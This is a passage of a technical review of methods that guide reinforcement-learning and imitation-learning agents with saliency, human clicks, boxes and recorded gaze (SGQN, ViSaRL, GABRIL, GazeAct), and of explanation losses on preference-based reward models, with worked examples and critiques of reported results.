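SGQN relies on the agent's saliency from the first training step, before the network has learned anything about the task. Bertoin and colleagues argue that this is harmless. A new network's saliency is close to random, so the mask keeps pixels scattered over the whole image. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so these pixels still contain enough information to estimate *Q*. The reward-based loss still penalises inaccurate values, and the consistency loss only affects which function is learned among those that fit the rewards equally well.

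That argument deals with a random start, but a shortcut is a harder case, because a function that uses one can fit the training rewards perfectly. Suppose a sign and a lamp are both lit whenever an action earns a reward of 1, and both dark when it earns nothing. With $x_1$ for the sign and $x_2$ for the lamp, let the critic be

$$
Q=w_1x_1+w_2x_2
$$

In training, any weights that add up to 1 give the correct *Q*. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the sign and 0.6 for the lamp, and the mask keeps only the input with the larger weight. When both are lit, *Q* is 1 on the full input and 0.6 on the masked one, so the consistency loss is 0.16. Reducing this loss lowers the sign's weight, and the reward-based loss raises the lamp's weight to compensate, until the sign's weight is 0 and the lamp's is 1.

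If the lamp later fails while the sign is lit, the original critic gives 0.4 instead of 1. The critic trained for consistency gives 0, because the loss has made it rely entirely on the lamp. If the sign had started with the weight of 0.6, the same process would have removed the critic's reliance on the lamp. Mask prediction doesn't correct the mistake, since it trains the encoder to find the lamp even when a photograph covers it. A human mask that excluded the lamp would prevent this reliance whatever the starting weights.

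Bertoin and colleagues did not plant a shortcut of this kind in their tests. The training background was fixed, so most of it carried little information about the return. Shadows come closest to a shortcut in these tasks because they move with the body and show its posture. SGQN's score fell by about 160 points from video easy to video hard, while SVEA's fell by about 370, which suggests that SGQN relied less on the ground and shadows. But the body may also be a clearer cue than its shadow, in which case saliency would have been higher on the body from the start.

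Sparse reward also remains a problem. While the critic's estimates are still flat, as in the fifty-square corridor, the consistency loss is close to zero and the decoder learns to predict noise.

Two later methods extend how SGQN uses the agent's own saliency. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SGQN's saliency does not stay on the relevant regions when the image changes. SGQN applies its consistency loss only to original frames, so the paper's method, SCPL, computes another mask for each altered frame and applies the loss to those frames too. SCPL also trains the encoder to predict rewards and the next frame's features, and penalises the actor when its action probabilities differ between the two versions of a frame.

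The penalty on the actor addresses a limitation of SGQN, whose consistency loss can affect the choice of action only indirectly. Sun and colleagues report average improvements over earlier methods of 14% on video hard, 39% on robot tasks and 69% in CARLA, a driving simulator. But their masks still come from the agent's own *Q*, so if the lamp remains visible in the altered frames, it can dominate both masks.

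The other method uses saliency before the agent has a task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recorded play without rewards, so that the agents could later take on tasks with different rewards. Their critic estimates values for a whole family of possible reward functions. The program keeps the pixels with the largest gradients, which gives a masked frame $o_\alpha$, and trains the encoder *f* on two prediction tasks:

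$$
\big\|D(f(o_\alpha),a)-s'\big\|^2+\big\|I(f(o_\alpha),s')-a\big\|^2
$$

Here $s'$ is the encoder's description of the next frame. The network *D* predicts $s'$ from the masked frame and the action, and the network *I* predicts the action from the masked frame and $s'$. The encoder also learns both tasks on full frames.

This method has a fixed reference point that SGQN lacks, because the recorded action is a correct label that doesn't change during training. Keeping an unchanging lamp in the mask doesn't help with the second task, since the lamp gives no clue to which action the agent took, but a shadow that moves with the robot would still be useful. In a task where a simulated walker has to stand, an agent's value estimates tracked the actual returns only weakly without this encoder and closely with it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masks, because the new encoder also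 trained on full frames.

### Human clicks before reinforcement learning

People can rule out a shortcut by marking what matters in an image, but only if their marks are collected and used. In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) asked annotators to click on the parts of a frame that mattered for the task, such as a drawer handle and the robot's gripper. The interface turns each click into a blurred spot on a saliency map. In a frame 256 pixels wide, the spot falls to 61% of its peak value 10 pixels from the click and to 14% at 20 pixels.

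The rest of the procedure runs in stages:

1. Any policy, even a random one, collects a set of images.
2. People annotate a few randomly chosen frames.
3. A saliency predictor called PiCANet learns from these annotations, then produces maps for all the other images.
4. An encoder trains on the pairs of images and maps.
5. The encoder's weights stay fixed while SAC learns a policy from its features and the rewards.

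In the fourth stage, the program cuts each image and its map into patches and hides three quarters of them. The encoder processes the visible patches, and decoders reconstruct the hidden ones. To reconstruct them well, the model has to learn how the contents of an image relate to the places people would click.

Liang and colleagues annotated only 10 frames per task for a real robot. They also trained the predictor on 5, 10, 20 and 30 annotated frames and compared its maps with human ones. The mean absolute error fell from 0.0086 with 5 frames to 0.0020 with 30, but these errors are small partly because most of each map is blank. A completely blank prediction would have an error of about 0.0096 for each separate click. The F-score, which combines missed and false highlights, is more informative, and it stayed at about 0.80 however many frames were used. A few frames may be enough because each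 task has the same robot, the same few objects and little change in the view.

### Success rates and ablations

Liang and colleagues tested ViSaRL on four simulated robot tasks from Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks. Object and goal positions changed at the start of every attempt. They trained each version three times and tested it on 50 attempts. Besides the pretrained encoder, they tried an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) that learned together with the policy and received the saliency map as part of its input. The success rates were as follows, in per cent:

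| | Reach | Drawer | Faucet | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, image only | 40 | 18 | 82 | 42 |
| CNN, image multiplied by map | 38 | 10 | 72 | 22 |
| CNN, map as an extra channel | 52 | 48 | 86 | 48 |
| Pretrained encoder, image only | 50 | 84 | 18 | 36 |
| Pretrained encoder, map in pretraining only | 48 | 88 | 40 | 52 |
| Pretrained encoder, map throughout | 62 | 94 | 62 | 64 |

Using the map throughout gave the best result in every task except Faucet. The four rates in the last row average 71%, although the printed average is 65%. The same encoder averaged 47% without any maps and 57% with maps in pretraining only. More than half of that gain came from Faucet, where results varied widely between runs. The pretrained encoder without maps did far worse there than the plain CNN, and the maps made up only part of the difference.

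The CNN's success rate depended on how the map entered the network. Multiplying the image by the map darkens everything that people didn't mark, which lowered the success rate in all four tasks. A CNN that received only the map succeeded in 2% to 10% of attempts. Liang and colleagues suggest that a blurred spot doesn't show the gripper's exact position and orientation. Adding the map as an extra channel leaves the image intact, so the network can use the map where it helps and ignore it elsewhere.

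Unlike Ex-AGIL, ViSaRL finishes training its predictor before the agent starts to learn. The success of ViSaRL's extra channel therefore fits the idea that changing input hurt Ex-AGIL's performance, though the tasks and learning algorithms differed.

To check whether any additional input would help, Liang and colleagues replaced the saliency map with a depth map or with surface normals, which show the direction each surface faces. Average success was 42% with depth and 46% with surface normals, no better than with images alone. Maps from a version of PiCANet trained on 10,553 ordinary photographs highlighted the robot arm but missed the drawer handle and the goal. Training an agent on those generic maps would have shown how much of ViSaRL's gain came from the human clicks.

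ViSaRL also did well with altered backgrounds. In four control tasks with video backgrounds, it averaged 748, compared with 534 for RAD, the better of the two methods it was tested against. But SGQN, which uses no human marks, averaged 894 on the same four tasks in the video easy test. This comparison is rough, because the two groups trained their agents differently. The test conditions were probably similar, since RAD averaged 490 in Bertoin and colleagues' version, close to its 534 in the ViSaRL test. SGQN had the advantage of training on frames blended with photographs, which resemble the test backgrounds, while ViSaRL used no such alterations when training the policy.

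The real robot, a tabletop arm, learned four tasks from 10 demonstrations each. Adding saliency raised its successes from 14 to 27 in 40 attempts. The largest gain was in putting an apple in a bowl, which rose from 1 success in 10 attempts to 6. The robot learned by behaviour cloning, so the result supports using the marks for robot vision but is not evidence about learning from rewards.

### What pretraining solves and what it leaves open

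Because the human marks never enter the reinforcement learning loss, nobody has to balance them against rare rewards, and they can't directly cause errors in the value estimates that bootstrapping would spread. ViSaRL's encoder also learns from the marks before the agent receives any reward. This doesn't shorten the search for the first reward, but it may help the agent learn more from that reward.

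But the policy can ignore the marks. The pretrained encoder has to reconstruct the whole image, including its background, so its features can still contain information about a shortcut. If a lamp predicts the reward in training, the policy may learn to use the lamp even if nobody marked it. ViSaRL has no equivalent of EXPAND's invariance loss, which would discourage this.

The predictor also has to work on frames that no one annotated. The view changes little in these tasks, but Guan and colleagues had warned that predicted masks may fail on unseen states. Each map also describes a single frame, so it can miss things that matter only later, like the key icon. Liang and colleagues propose having people annotate video clips for longer tasks with several objects.

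The full method needs the predictor whenever the agent acts. Liang and colleagues removed two of its layers, which cut the time per frame from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds with little visible loss of quality. The real robot chose an action five times a second, so the shorter time fit easily within the 0.2 seconds between actions. The version that uses maps only in pretraining needs no predictor afterwards, but its average success rate in simulation was 14 points lower.

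### Boxes as an extra input channel

The feedback platform *Uni-RLHF* takes its extra-channel method from ViSaRL but trains the saliency predictor on boxes instead of clicks. As in Guan and colleagues' interface, a detector draws the boxes and the annotator deselects the irrelevant ones. Uni-RLHF trains the encoder together with the policy, as ViSaRL does in its CNN experiments, so no separate pretraining stage builds the marks into the features.

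As with the full version of ViSaRL, no explanation loss competes with the reward, but the agent needs the predictor whenever it acts. *Uni-RLHF* describes the method but tests only other kinds of feedback, such as choosing the better of two clips or marking important moments. About 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning supplied the labels. On one driving task, their labels agreed with those of experts 98% of the time after they had seen worked examples and a filter had removed unreliable answers. How well such workers would agree on boxes is unknown.

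In one illustration, the detector boxes everything in an Atari frame containing a key, monsters and ladders, and the ladders are given as an example of objects to deselect. But the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has to climb ladders, and Guan and colleagues' annotation program for that game counted them as relevant. If the map is added as an extra channel, a deselected ladder is still visible in the colour image, so the agent can learn to use it from rewards. The platform's other option, multiplying the image by the map, could hide the ladder from the agent altogether.

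## GABRIL and GazeAct: recorded gaze in imitation learning

Behaviour cloning avoids most of the problems that explanation losses cause in reinforcement learning. Each recorded frame is labelled with the expert's action, and the label stays the same throughout training. Training uses no rewards, so it doesn't matter if they are rare. It also doesn't compute targets from the network's own estimates, so an error in one state doesn't spread to the targets for other states.

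A cloned policy is trained on frames from the expert's play, but once it is in control, its own actions determine what it sees, and its mistakes can compound. GABRIL and GazeAct record where the expert looks as well as what the expert does, to make cloned policies more reliable. Recording gaze takes little extra effort, since the expert's gaze is already part of performing the task.

### Causal confusion

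Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy relies on something that correlates with the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks trained on the same driver's recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

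Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and ten stops, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that brakes only when the light is on is wrong on just the 20 frames where the driver presses or releases the pedal, so it is 98% accurate. On the road, the light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake and the light never comes on.

Held-out recordings can't reveal this fault, because the light predicts the driver's actions just as well in them. The policy causes the distribution shift when it takes over the controls, whereas in Decoy MNIST the experimenters caused it by randomising the grey squares.

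De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in Atari games by drawing the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. In Pong, networks given the number predicted held-out expert actions better than networks without it, but scored lower when they played. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) found the problem in ordinary Pong as well, where cloned policies relied on the digits of the score (*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*).

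As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that can act on any subset of the factors in its input, then searched for the right subset. The search requires either running the candidate policies in the game or asking an expert what to do in selected states. Recorded gaze might supply some of the same information without doing either.

### GABRIL's gaze mask

GABRIL stands for Gaze-Based Regularization in Imitation Learning. For each recorded frame, an eye tracker gives one point on the screen. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, combine the points from neighbouring frames into a mask, because people remember what they have just looked at and often look at an object shortly before it matters:

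$$
\bar g_i=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal N\big([x_{i+j},y_{i+j}],\,\gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\big)
$$

Each term is a round Gaussian spot centred on the gaze point of a frame *j* steps away. The constant $\gamma$ sets the width of the spot, $\alpha$ makes spots from more distant frames fainter, and $\beta$ makes them wider. Scaling the sum to lie between 0 and 1 gives the mask $g_i$. The mask can include gaze from later frames because training happens after the recording.

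In the Atari games, $\alpha$ is 0.7. If a player looks at an enemy for three frames and then looks at their own ship, the enemy gets a weight of 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34, or about 1.5, and the ship gets 1. If the player keeps looking at the ship for three more frames, the ship's weight rises to about 2.5. A spot the eyes only pass over gets much less. The mask therefore gives more weight to fixations, when the eyes rest on something, than to the quick jumps between them.

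The mask mostly reflects recent gaze. A gaze point from ten frames ago, which is a second or less at the recorded speeds of 10 to 20 frames per second, has a weight of about 3%. The mask is also blurry. Assuming $\gamma$ = 15 is measured in pixels, a single spot is above half its peak brightness over about a seventh of the 84 by 84 frame.

### The loss on the last activation map

The policy consists of an image encoder $\psi$, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, and an action predictor *f*. To compare the encoder with the gaze mask, the program takes the absolute value of every feature and averages over the maps. It then applies a softmax, which turns the averages into positive shares that sum to 1, and enlarges the result to the size of the frame. With $\phi$ for these steps, the training loss is

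$$
L=L_{BC}+\frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\phi(\psi(o_i))-g_i\big\|_F^2
$$

where $L_{BC}$ is the usual cloning loss, *N* the number of frames $o_i$ and *M* the number of pixels in a mask. The double bars with a square stand for the sum of squared differences over all pixels.

Attention-Align also used a squared error, and its network could reduce that error by turning attention down everywhere. GABRIL's softmax prevents this, because lowering one share raises the others. But it also limits how closely the network can match the mask. Suppose the map has only four cells, with mask values of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. These add up to 1.9, but the shares must add up to 1, so the closest match is 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. The third cell gets no activation in that match, even though it might mark something the player looked at six frames ago.

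This loss doesn't require choosing an output to explain or computing second derivatives. But it supervises only how active the encoder is at each location, not how much each location affects the action, so the action predictor can still put large weights on weak activations outside the mask.

### The invertibility condition in Proposition 1

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also give a proof that gaze can make a policy robust. They divide whatever determines an image into causal factors *s*, such as the traffic light, and confounding factors *t*, such as the brake light on the dashboard. A policy is robust if changing *t* while *s* stays fixed doesn't change its actions. The proof assumes that the confounders don't affect the expert's gaze either:

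$$
P(g\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t))=P(g\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t'))
$$

The word "do" means that someone sets the factors to these values instead of observing them. Under Proposition 1, the policy is robust if $\phi$ reproduces the gaze mask exactly and is invertible, so that the mask determines the encoder's features. The policy's action is then $f(\phi^{-1}(g))$, which depends only on the gaze mask. Since *t* can't affect the mask, it can't affect the action.

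A policy like this would be useless on the road. A driver approaching a traffic light looks at it whether it is red or green, so the two gaze masks can be identical, and a policy that depends on the mask alone would act the same in both cases. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that the encoder has to keep more than gaze information, and that $\phi$ will therefore not be invertible in practice. Their own $\phi$ is not invertible, since two feature maps with values of 3 and −1 at some location give the same average absolute value as two with values of 1 and 3.

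Without invertibility, the proof no longer applies, so the case for GABRIL depends on its experiments. The extra information that separates red from green could also include the brake light. Suppose a feature at the gazed-at location responds to a patch of the image large enough to include the dashboard, and is +2 when the brake light is on and −2 when it is off. The absolute value is 2 either way, so the gaze loss is the same, but the action predictor can use the sign.

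### Coverage-based gaze loss and object dropout

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared GABRIL with several other methods. One was the coverage-based gaze loss from *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). It treats the gaze map *g* and the encoder's last activation map *f*′ as two distributions, each summing to 1, and adds

$$
\sum_{ij}g_{ij}\log\frac{g_{ij}}{f'_{ij}}
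$$

to the cloning loss. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with gaze first, so neglecting a gazed-at region is costly. Suppose the gaze is split equally between two objects. An activation map that gives 0.35 to each object and 0.30 to the background has a loss of 0.36. One that gives 0.90 to the first object, 0.05 to the second and 0.05 to the background has a loss of 0.86.

Saran and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing activation in regions where the player didn't look, because players also use things they remember. Their formula only partly achieves this. The shares of activation sum to 1, so any activation on the background leaves less for the objects, and the loss reaches zero only when the background gets none.

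Saran and colleagues reported an average improvement of 95% over plain cloning across 20 games, using 15 minutes of play per game. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the same loss on their own recordings of 15 games, where it improved scores by an average of 1.4%. Plain cloning had performed poorly on the older recordings, possibly because the players were not experts, so they made new ones. Low starting scores can easily inflate percentage improvements. For example, a single game that goes from 10 points to 60 adds 25 percentage points to an average over 20 games.

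The other useful comparison is OREO (Object-aware Regularization), which uses no human marks. Park and colleagues first train a separate network to compress each frame into a grid of codes from a list of 512. Similar-looking things, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same code. While the policy learns, OREO randomly switches off each code with probability 0.5, which removes the features at every location with that code. A policy that relies only on the action number drawn in the corner will often have to act without it. But OREO is just as likely to remove the ball, because it has no information about which one matters.

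### Atari and driving scores

For the main test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of expert play. They trained eight networks per method in each game, once on ordinary frames and once with the previous action drawn on the screen, and tested every network 100 times. Mean scores in six of the games were as follows:

| | Cloning | OREO | GABRIL | Cloning, action drawn | OREO, action drawn | GABRIL, action drawn |
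|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 734 | 1,080 | 1,123 | 263 | 492 | 437 |
| Freeway | 22.4 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Frostbite | 1,652 | 1,971 | 1,888 | 991 | 1,116 | 1,602 |
| Q*bert | 8,646 | 10,085 | 9,306 | 3,597 | 4,508 | 5,840 |
| Road Runner | 13,118 | 15,622 | 12,759 | 9,177 | 9,819 | 9,166 |
| Seaquest | 506 | 464 | 675 | 406 | 389 | 568 |
| Mean change from cloning, all 15 games | | +13.0% | +13.0% | | +11.3% | +27.1% |

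In the ordinary games, GABRIL and OREO improved on cloning by the same average amount, so the gaze recordings gave no advantage over OREO's method of dropping objects at random. When the action was drawn on the screen as a number, GABRIL's average improvement was more than twice OREO's. Gaze should help most in this case, since an expert has no reason to look at the number.

But GABRIL prevented only part of the loss. Drawing the action lowered scores by an average of 30% for plain cloning and 22% for GABRIL. With the action drawn, GABRIL scored higher than cloning in 14 of the 15 games, but it matched cloning's score without the drawing in only four games. In Demon Attack, both methods lost more than 60% of their score.

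Combining GABRIL with OREO raised the average improvement to 21.9% in the ordinary games and 29.3% in those with the drawn action. GABRIL may not need gaze recordings for every frame, since it still performed reasonably well in two games when only 20% of the frames had gaze data.

The driving test used the CARLA simulator, with 200 expert drives totalling 71 minutes. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other faults. On routes that appeared in the training data, GABRIL scored 57.9 and plain cloning 49.7. On new routes, the scores were 25.6 and 17.0. AGIL, which needs a gaze prediction while driving, scored 25.4 on the new routes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one network per method, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

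According to the paper's abstract, GABRIL's improvement over cloning is around 179% more than that of other methods in Atari and 76% more in CARLA. These percentages compare improvements rather than scores. On the familiar routes in CARLA, GABRIL gained 8.2 points and the next best method gained 4.7, which is the source of the 76% figure, but GABRIL's score was only about 7% higher. The next best method, a contrastive one published by Biswas et al. in 2024, trains on copies of each image with either the gazed-at or the remaining regions blurred.

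For Atari, the reported averages give GABRIL a smaller advantage than 179%. GABRIL improved on behavior cloning by 13.0% in the ordinary games and 27.1% in the games with the drawn action. The closest competitor among the methods that don't use dropout improved on it by 5.2% and 12.8%, so GABRIL's gains were 150% and 112% larger.

### GazeAct: gaze on a robot's cameras

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real robot arms and to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Twenty people operated the robot remotely while watching its camera feed on a screen with an eye tracker. Each person demonstrated each of 40 tasks 15 times, for 12,000 demonstrations in total. Because the operators looked at the robot's own camera images, their gaze points are already in the coordinates of the images the policy receives.

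The operator sees one camera at a time, but the policy receives images from several, so the program transfers each gaze point to the other views. It uses depth measurements and the known camera positions to calculate where the point should appear, then matches local image details to correct the estimate. On 300 frames that a person checked, the correction reduced the average error from 2.57 to 1.36 patches. A patch is one of the small squares the model divides an image into.

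The loss acts on the model's attention. In the layer where language and vision meet, the instruction assigns a share of attention to each patch:

$$
S=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{lang}}K_{\text{vis}}^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad
L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}(G\,\|\,S)
$$

$Q_{\text{lang}}$ is a vector computed from the instruction, $K_{\text{vis}}$ contains a vector for each patch, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. A patch gets more attention when its vector matches the instruction's. *G* is the gaze map, converted into the share of gaze on each patch. Gaze is the first argument of the divergence, as in the loss of Saran and colleagues. After training, the robot needs no eye tracker or gaze predictor.

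Pani and colleagues tested 18 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or placing a pill in a case, giving each policy 100 attempts per task. The gaze loss raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6%, and every task improved, by 3 to 25 percentage points. The 95% intervals for the averages are about ±2 points, but they reflect variation between attempts, not between training runs.

In half of the attempts, the experimenters moved objects, changed the appearance of nearby ones or added distractors. With the gaze loss, success rose from 40.3% to 50.3% in these attempts and from 55.8% to 66.8% in the familiar scenes. Changing the scene lowered success by 16.5 points for the gaze-trained policy and 15.5 points for the one trained without gaze. The gaze loss produced a better policy overall, but these results don't show that it made the policy less sensitive to changes in the scene.

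### Loss weight and alternative targets

Pani and colleagues used six of the tasks to test the weight $\lambda$ and the source of the target. Average success rates were as follows:

| Target | Weight | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Recorded gaze | 10 | 38.0% |
| Machine-predicted gaze | not listed | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | not listed | 55.5% |
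| Equal shares for all patches | not listed | 49.5% |

A weight ten times too high removed the entire benefit, whereas Ross and colleagues had found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference with the gradient penalty on classifiers. GABRIL's weights also vary widely, from 10 in Atari to 0.0001 in CARLA, and Saran and colleagues list the extensive tuning their loss requires as a limitation. Balancing the two losses therefore remains a problem even when every frame has an expert action.

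Matching gaze more closely can also make a model worse at its task. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), a model that answers questions about pictures learned to look where people look after training on raw gaze recordings, but it performed worse than the original model.

The alternative targets test whether any pressure on attention would help, whatever its source. Equal shares and central targets both made the policy worse than no target at all, so the content of the gaze map matters. Machine-predicted gaze provided more than half of the improvement without any eye tracking. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses this kind of predicted gaze, which avoids the need to record it.

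The poor result for central targets also matters for the main method, because the program uses the centre of the image as the target when it can't transfer a gaze point to another camera. In five representative tasks, this happened for about 29% of the right wrist camera's targets and 21% of the left's. Leaving out the gaze loss for those images might work better.

A better machine-made target might replace recorded gaze. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) give a vision-language model each scene and the expert's action, and ask which objects mattered for that action. For example, a pedestrian on the road should count, but not one on the pavement. They then train the policy with a penalty on activations away from the chosen objects. On the driving data recorded for GABRIL, they report better results than methods that use human gaze.

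This doesn't contradict the GazeAct ablation, because Pani and colleagues' predictor estimates where people look, while the vision-language model predicts which objects explain an action. Nobody has yet compared these two targets with recorded gaze on the same robot tasks.

*ActGaze* (2026) gets its attention targets from the policy itself. It alters parts of the image, measures how much the predicted action changes, and trains the policy to attend to the parts with a large effect. As with SGQN, a policy that initially relies on a shortcut can pass it on to its targets, and the paper acknowledges that such biases may persist.

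### When gaze is a poor explanation

Experts sometimes look at things that have nothing to do with their next action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded recordings in which the player was distracted, and they note that confounders can attract even an expert's eyes. If that happened, it would violate the assumption behind their proof, and the loss would strengthen the network's response to the confounder. In driving, for example, the brake light is on the dashboard, which drivers look at for other reasons.

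The equipment used for demonstrations can also change where people look. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, had 16 people move a fork or spoon to a cup or a knife rest, using their own hands or various devices for demonstrating to robots. For each attempt, they measured whether the person's gaze was closer on average to the relevant object or to the hand or gripper. Some devices shifted gaze from the objects to the gripper because operators had to watch what it was doing. Policies trained on such gaze performed worse, sometimes worse than policies trained without gaze.

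The gripper's position matters for the movement, but a robot's joint sensors already provide it, so extra visual attention to the gripper may add little and take attention away from the object. One of the devices in the study was ALOHA, the remote-control system that Pani and colleagues used. GazeAct's operators watched a camera feed instead of the robot itself, so their gaze may have shifted less. Alternatively, GazeAct may have improved success despite such a shift.

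An eye tracker also misses what people see without looking at it directly. A driver can keep to a lane by seeing its edges in peripheral vision. Gong and colleagues give this as one reason gaze needs careful tuning as a model of attention. The program that drew boxes for EXPAND marked the lanes in Enduro, but a gaze mask may leave them out, and GABRIL's loss would then suppress the features there. GABRIL did no better than cloning in ordinary Enduro (315 against 319), which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

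Objects that the player remembers without looking at them are even harder to capture with gaze. In Breakout, Saran and colleagues found that a trained reinforcement learning agent depended on more of the screen than people looked at. GABRIL's mask keeps an object for about a second after the player last looks at it. This helps with an enemy the player has just checked, but it would not help with the key icon, which the player may have last looked at several rooms ago.

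Gaze also can't remove misleading clues that are spread over time. A policy that receives several frames at once can often infer the previous action from the movement between them. In recordings of a car waiting at a traffic light, a car that has been still for several frames nearly always stays still in the next one. A policy can learn to stay still because it was still before, and then never set off. This is the copycat problem, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL isn't designed to solve it. The driver has to watch the road and the other cars, and the same pixels reveal that the car is standing still, so a mask over regions of the image can't separate the reason for the driver's action from the misleading clue.

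## Explanations attached to a learned reward

Behaviour cloning needs an expert who can do the task, but people can often judge tasks they can't do themselves. For example, most people can tell which of two clips shows a simulated one-legged robot hopping better, though few could steer the robot. Preference-based reinforcement learning trains agents on these judgements. People compare pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, and a network called the reward model learns from their choices to predict a reward for every step. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise the predicted reward.

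The reward model is trained by supervised learning, so an explanation loss can again accompany a fixed label, in this case the person's choice between two clips. Choosing which output to explain is also easier than it was for *Q* or *V*. In the two-door game, the reward for opening a door depends only on the sign, so a mask that marks the sign and not the gauge is correct for the reward, although it was wrong for the state value.

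### From a choice to a reward

Let $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ be the reward that the model predicts for the state and action at step *t*, and let *R* be the sum of these predictions over a clip. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices, turns the sums for clips A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

$$
P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}},\qquad L_{\text{pref}}=-\log P(\text{chosen clip})
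$$

This loss is the cross-entropy of a two-class classifier, so *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing which clips to show people, treats reward learning as binary classification.

In the game where the player has to carry a key to a distant door, suppose the player picks up the key at the second of four steps in clip A and runs past it in clip B. An untrained reward model predicts rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 for the steps of A, a total of 0.6, and 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for the steps of B, a total of 1.0. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then about 0.40. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.40, or about 0.91. Raising every prediction for A by 0.1 and lowering every prediction for B by 0.1 swaps the totals, which raises the probability to 0.60 and reduces the loss to 0.51.

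Because the loss depends only on the totals, its derivative is the same for every step of a clip: −0.60 in A and +0.60 in B. It therefore does not single out the second step. A model that gives all the extra reward to the pick-up fits this choice no better than one that gives it to the wall colour in the last frame. More comparisons can separate the two models, but each takes a person's time. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers on human feedback in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and described pairwise comparison as a very limited way to give feedback.

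### Marking the decisive steps

Karalus has the annotator supply the missing information by marking the steps in both clips that determined the choice. In clip A, that would be the second step.

Such a mark helps with delayed credit, the problem of tracing a late reward back to the action that earned it. If the door is twenty steps from the key and only the door gives a reward, Q-learning has to carry value back from the door to the key through twenty bootstrapped targets. A reward model that credits the pick-up rewards the agent at that step. Marking pixels doesn't achieve this, because the marks show where to look in a frame but not which frame mattered. Even if someone boxed the key and its icon in every frame of both clips, the preference loss would still push up the predictions for all four steps of A equally. A person explaining why clip A is better will also think of the key, which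 someone marking what matters for the next jump may leave out.

To compare the marks with the reward model, the program computes a saliency score for each step. It takes the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to each entry $x_{tj}$ of that step's state and action, and averages it over *n* = 16 slightly noisy copies of the input, a technique called SmoothGrad. It then adds up the absolute values:

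$$
\xi_t=\sum_j\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_{tj}}(x_t+\epsilon_i)\Big|
$$

The explanation loss treats each step as a yes-or-no prediction. Let $e_t$ be 1 for a marked step and 0 for an unmarked one, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Then

$$
L_{\text{ann}}=-\sum_t\big[e_t\log\sigma(\xi_t)+(1-e_t)\log(1-\sigma(\xi_t))\big]
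$$

A sparsity term, the sum of the scores $\xi_t$, favours explanations that rest on few steps. The total loss is the preference loss plus 0.25 times the annotation loss plus 0.23 times the sparsity term.

If the program follows the printed formulas, these weights make the annotation and sparsity terms together push saliency down, even at marked steps. A score can't be negative, so $\sigma(\xi_t)$ is at least 0.5, and raising the score of a marked step by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the annotation loss by at most 0.5$\delta$. After weighting, that reduction is at most 0.125$\delta$, while the sparsity term rises by 0.23$\delta$. The downward push is stronger at unmarked steps, where the same increase in score raises the two terms by at least 0.355$\delta$ in total. Overall, the method would then resemble a gradient penalty on every step, with a smaller penalty on marked ones, and only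 the preference loss could increase saliency.

A saliency score also measures how steeply the predicted reward changes with the input, while credit depends on how high the reward is. A high score at the pick-up means that a slightly different state would have received a different reward. The preference has to determine whether the reward there is high or low. The network can also give a high reward to an unmarked step whose score is zero, because small changes to the input don't change the predicted reward there. A linear reward model has the same slope at every step, so the marks couldn't distinguish between its steps.

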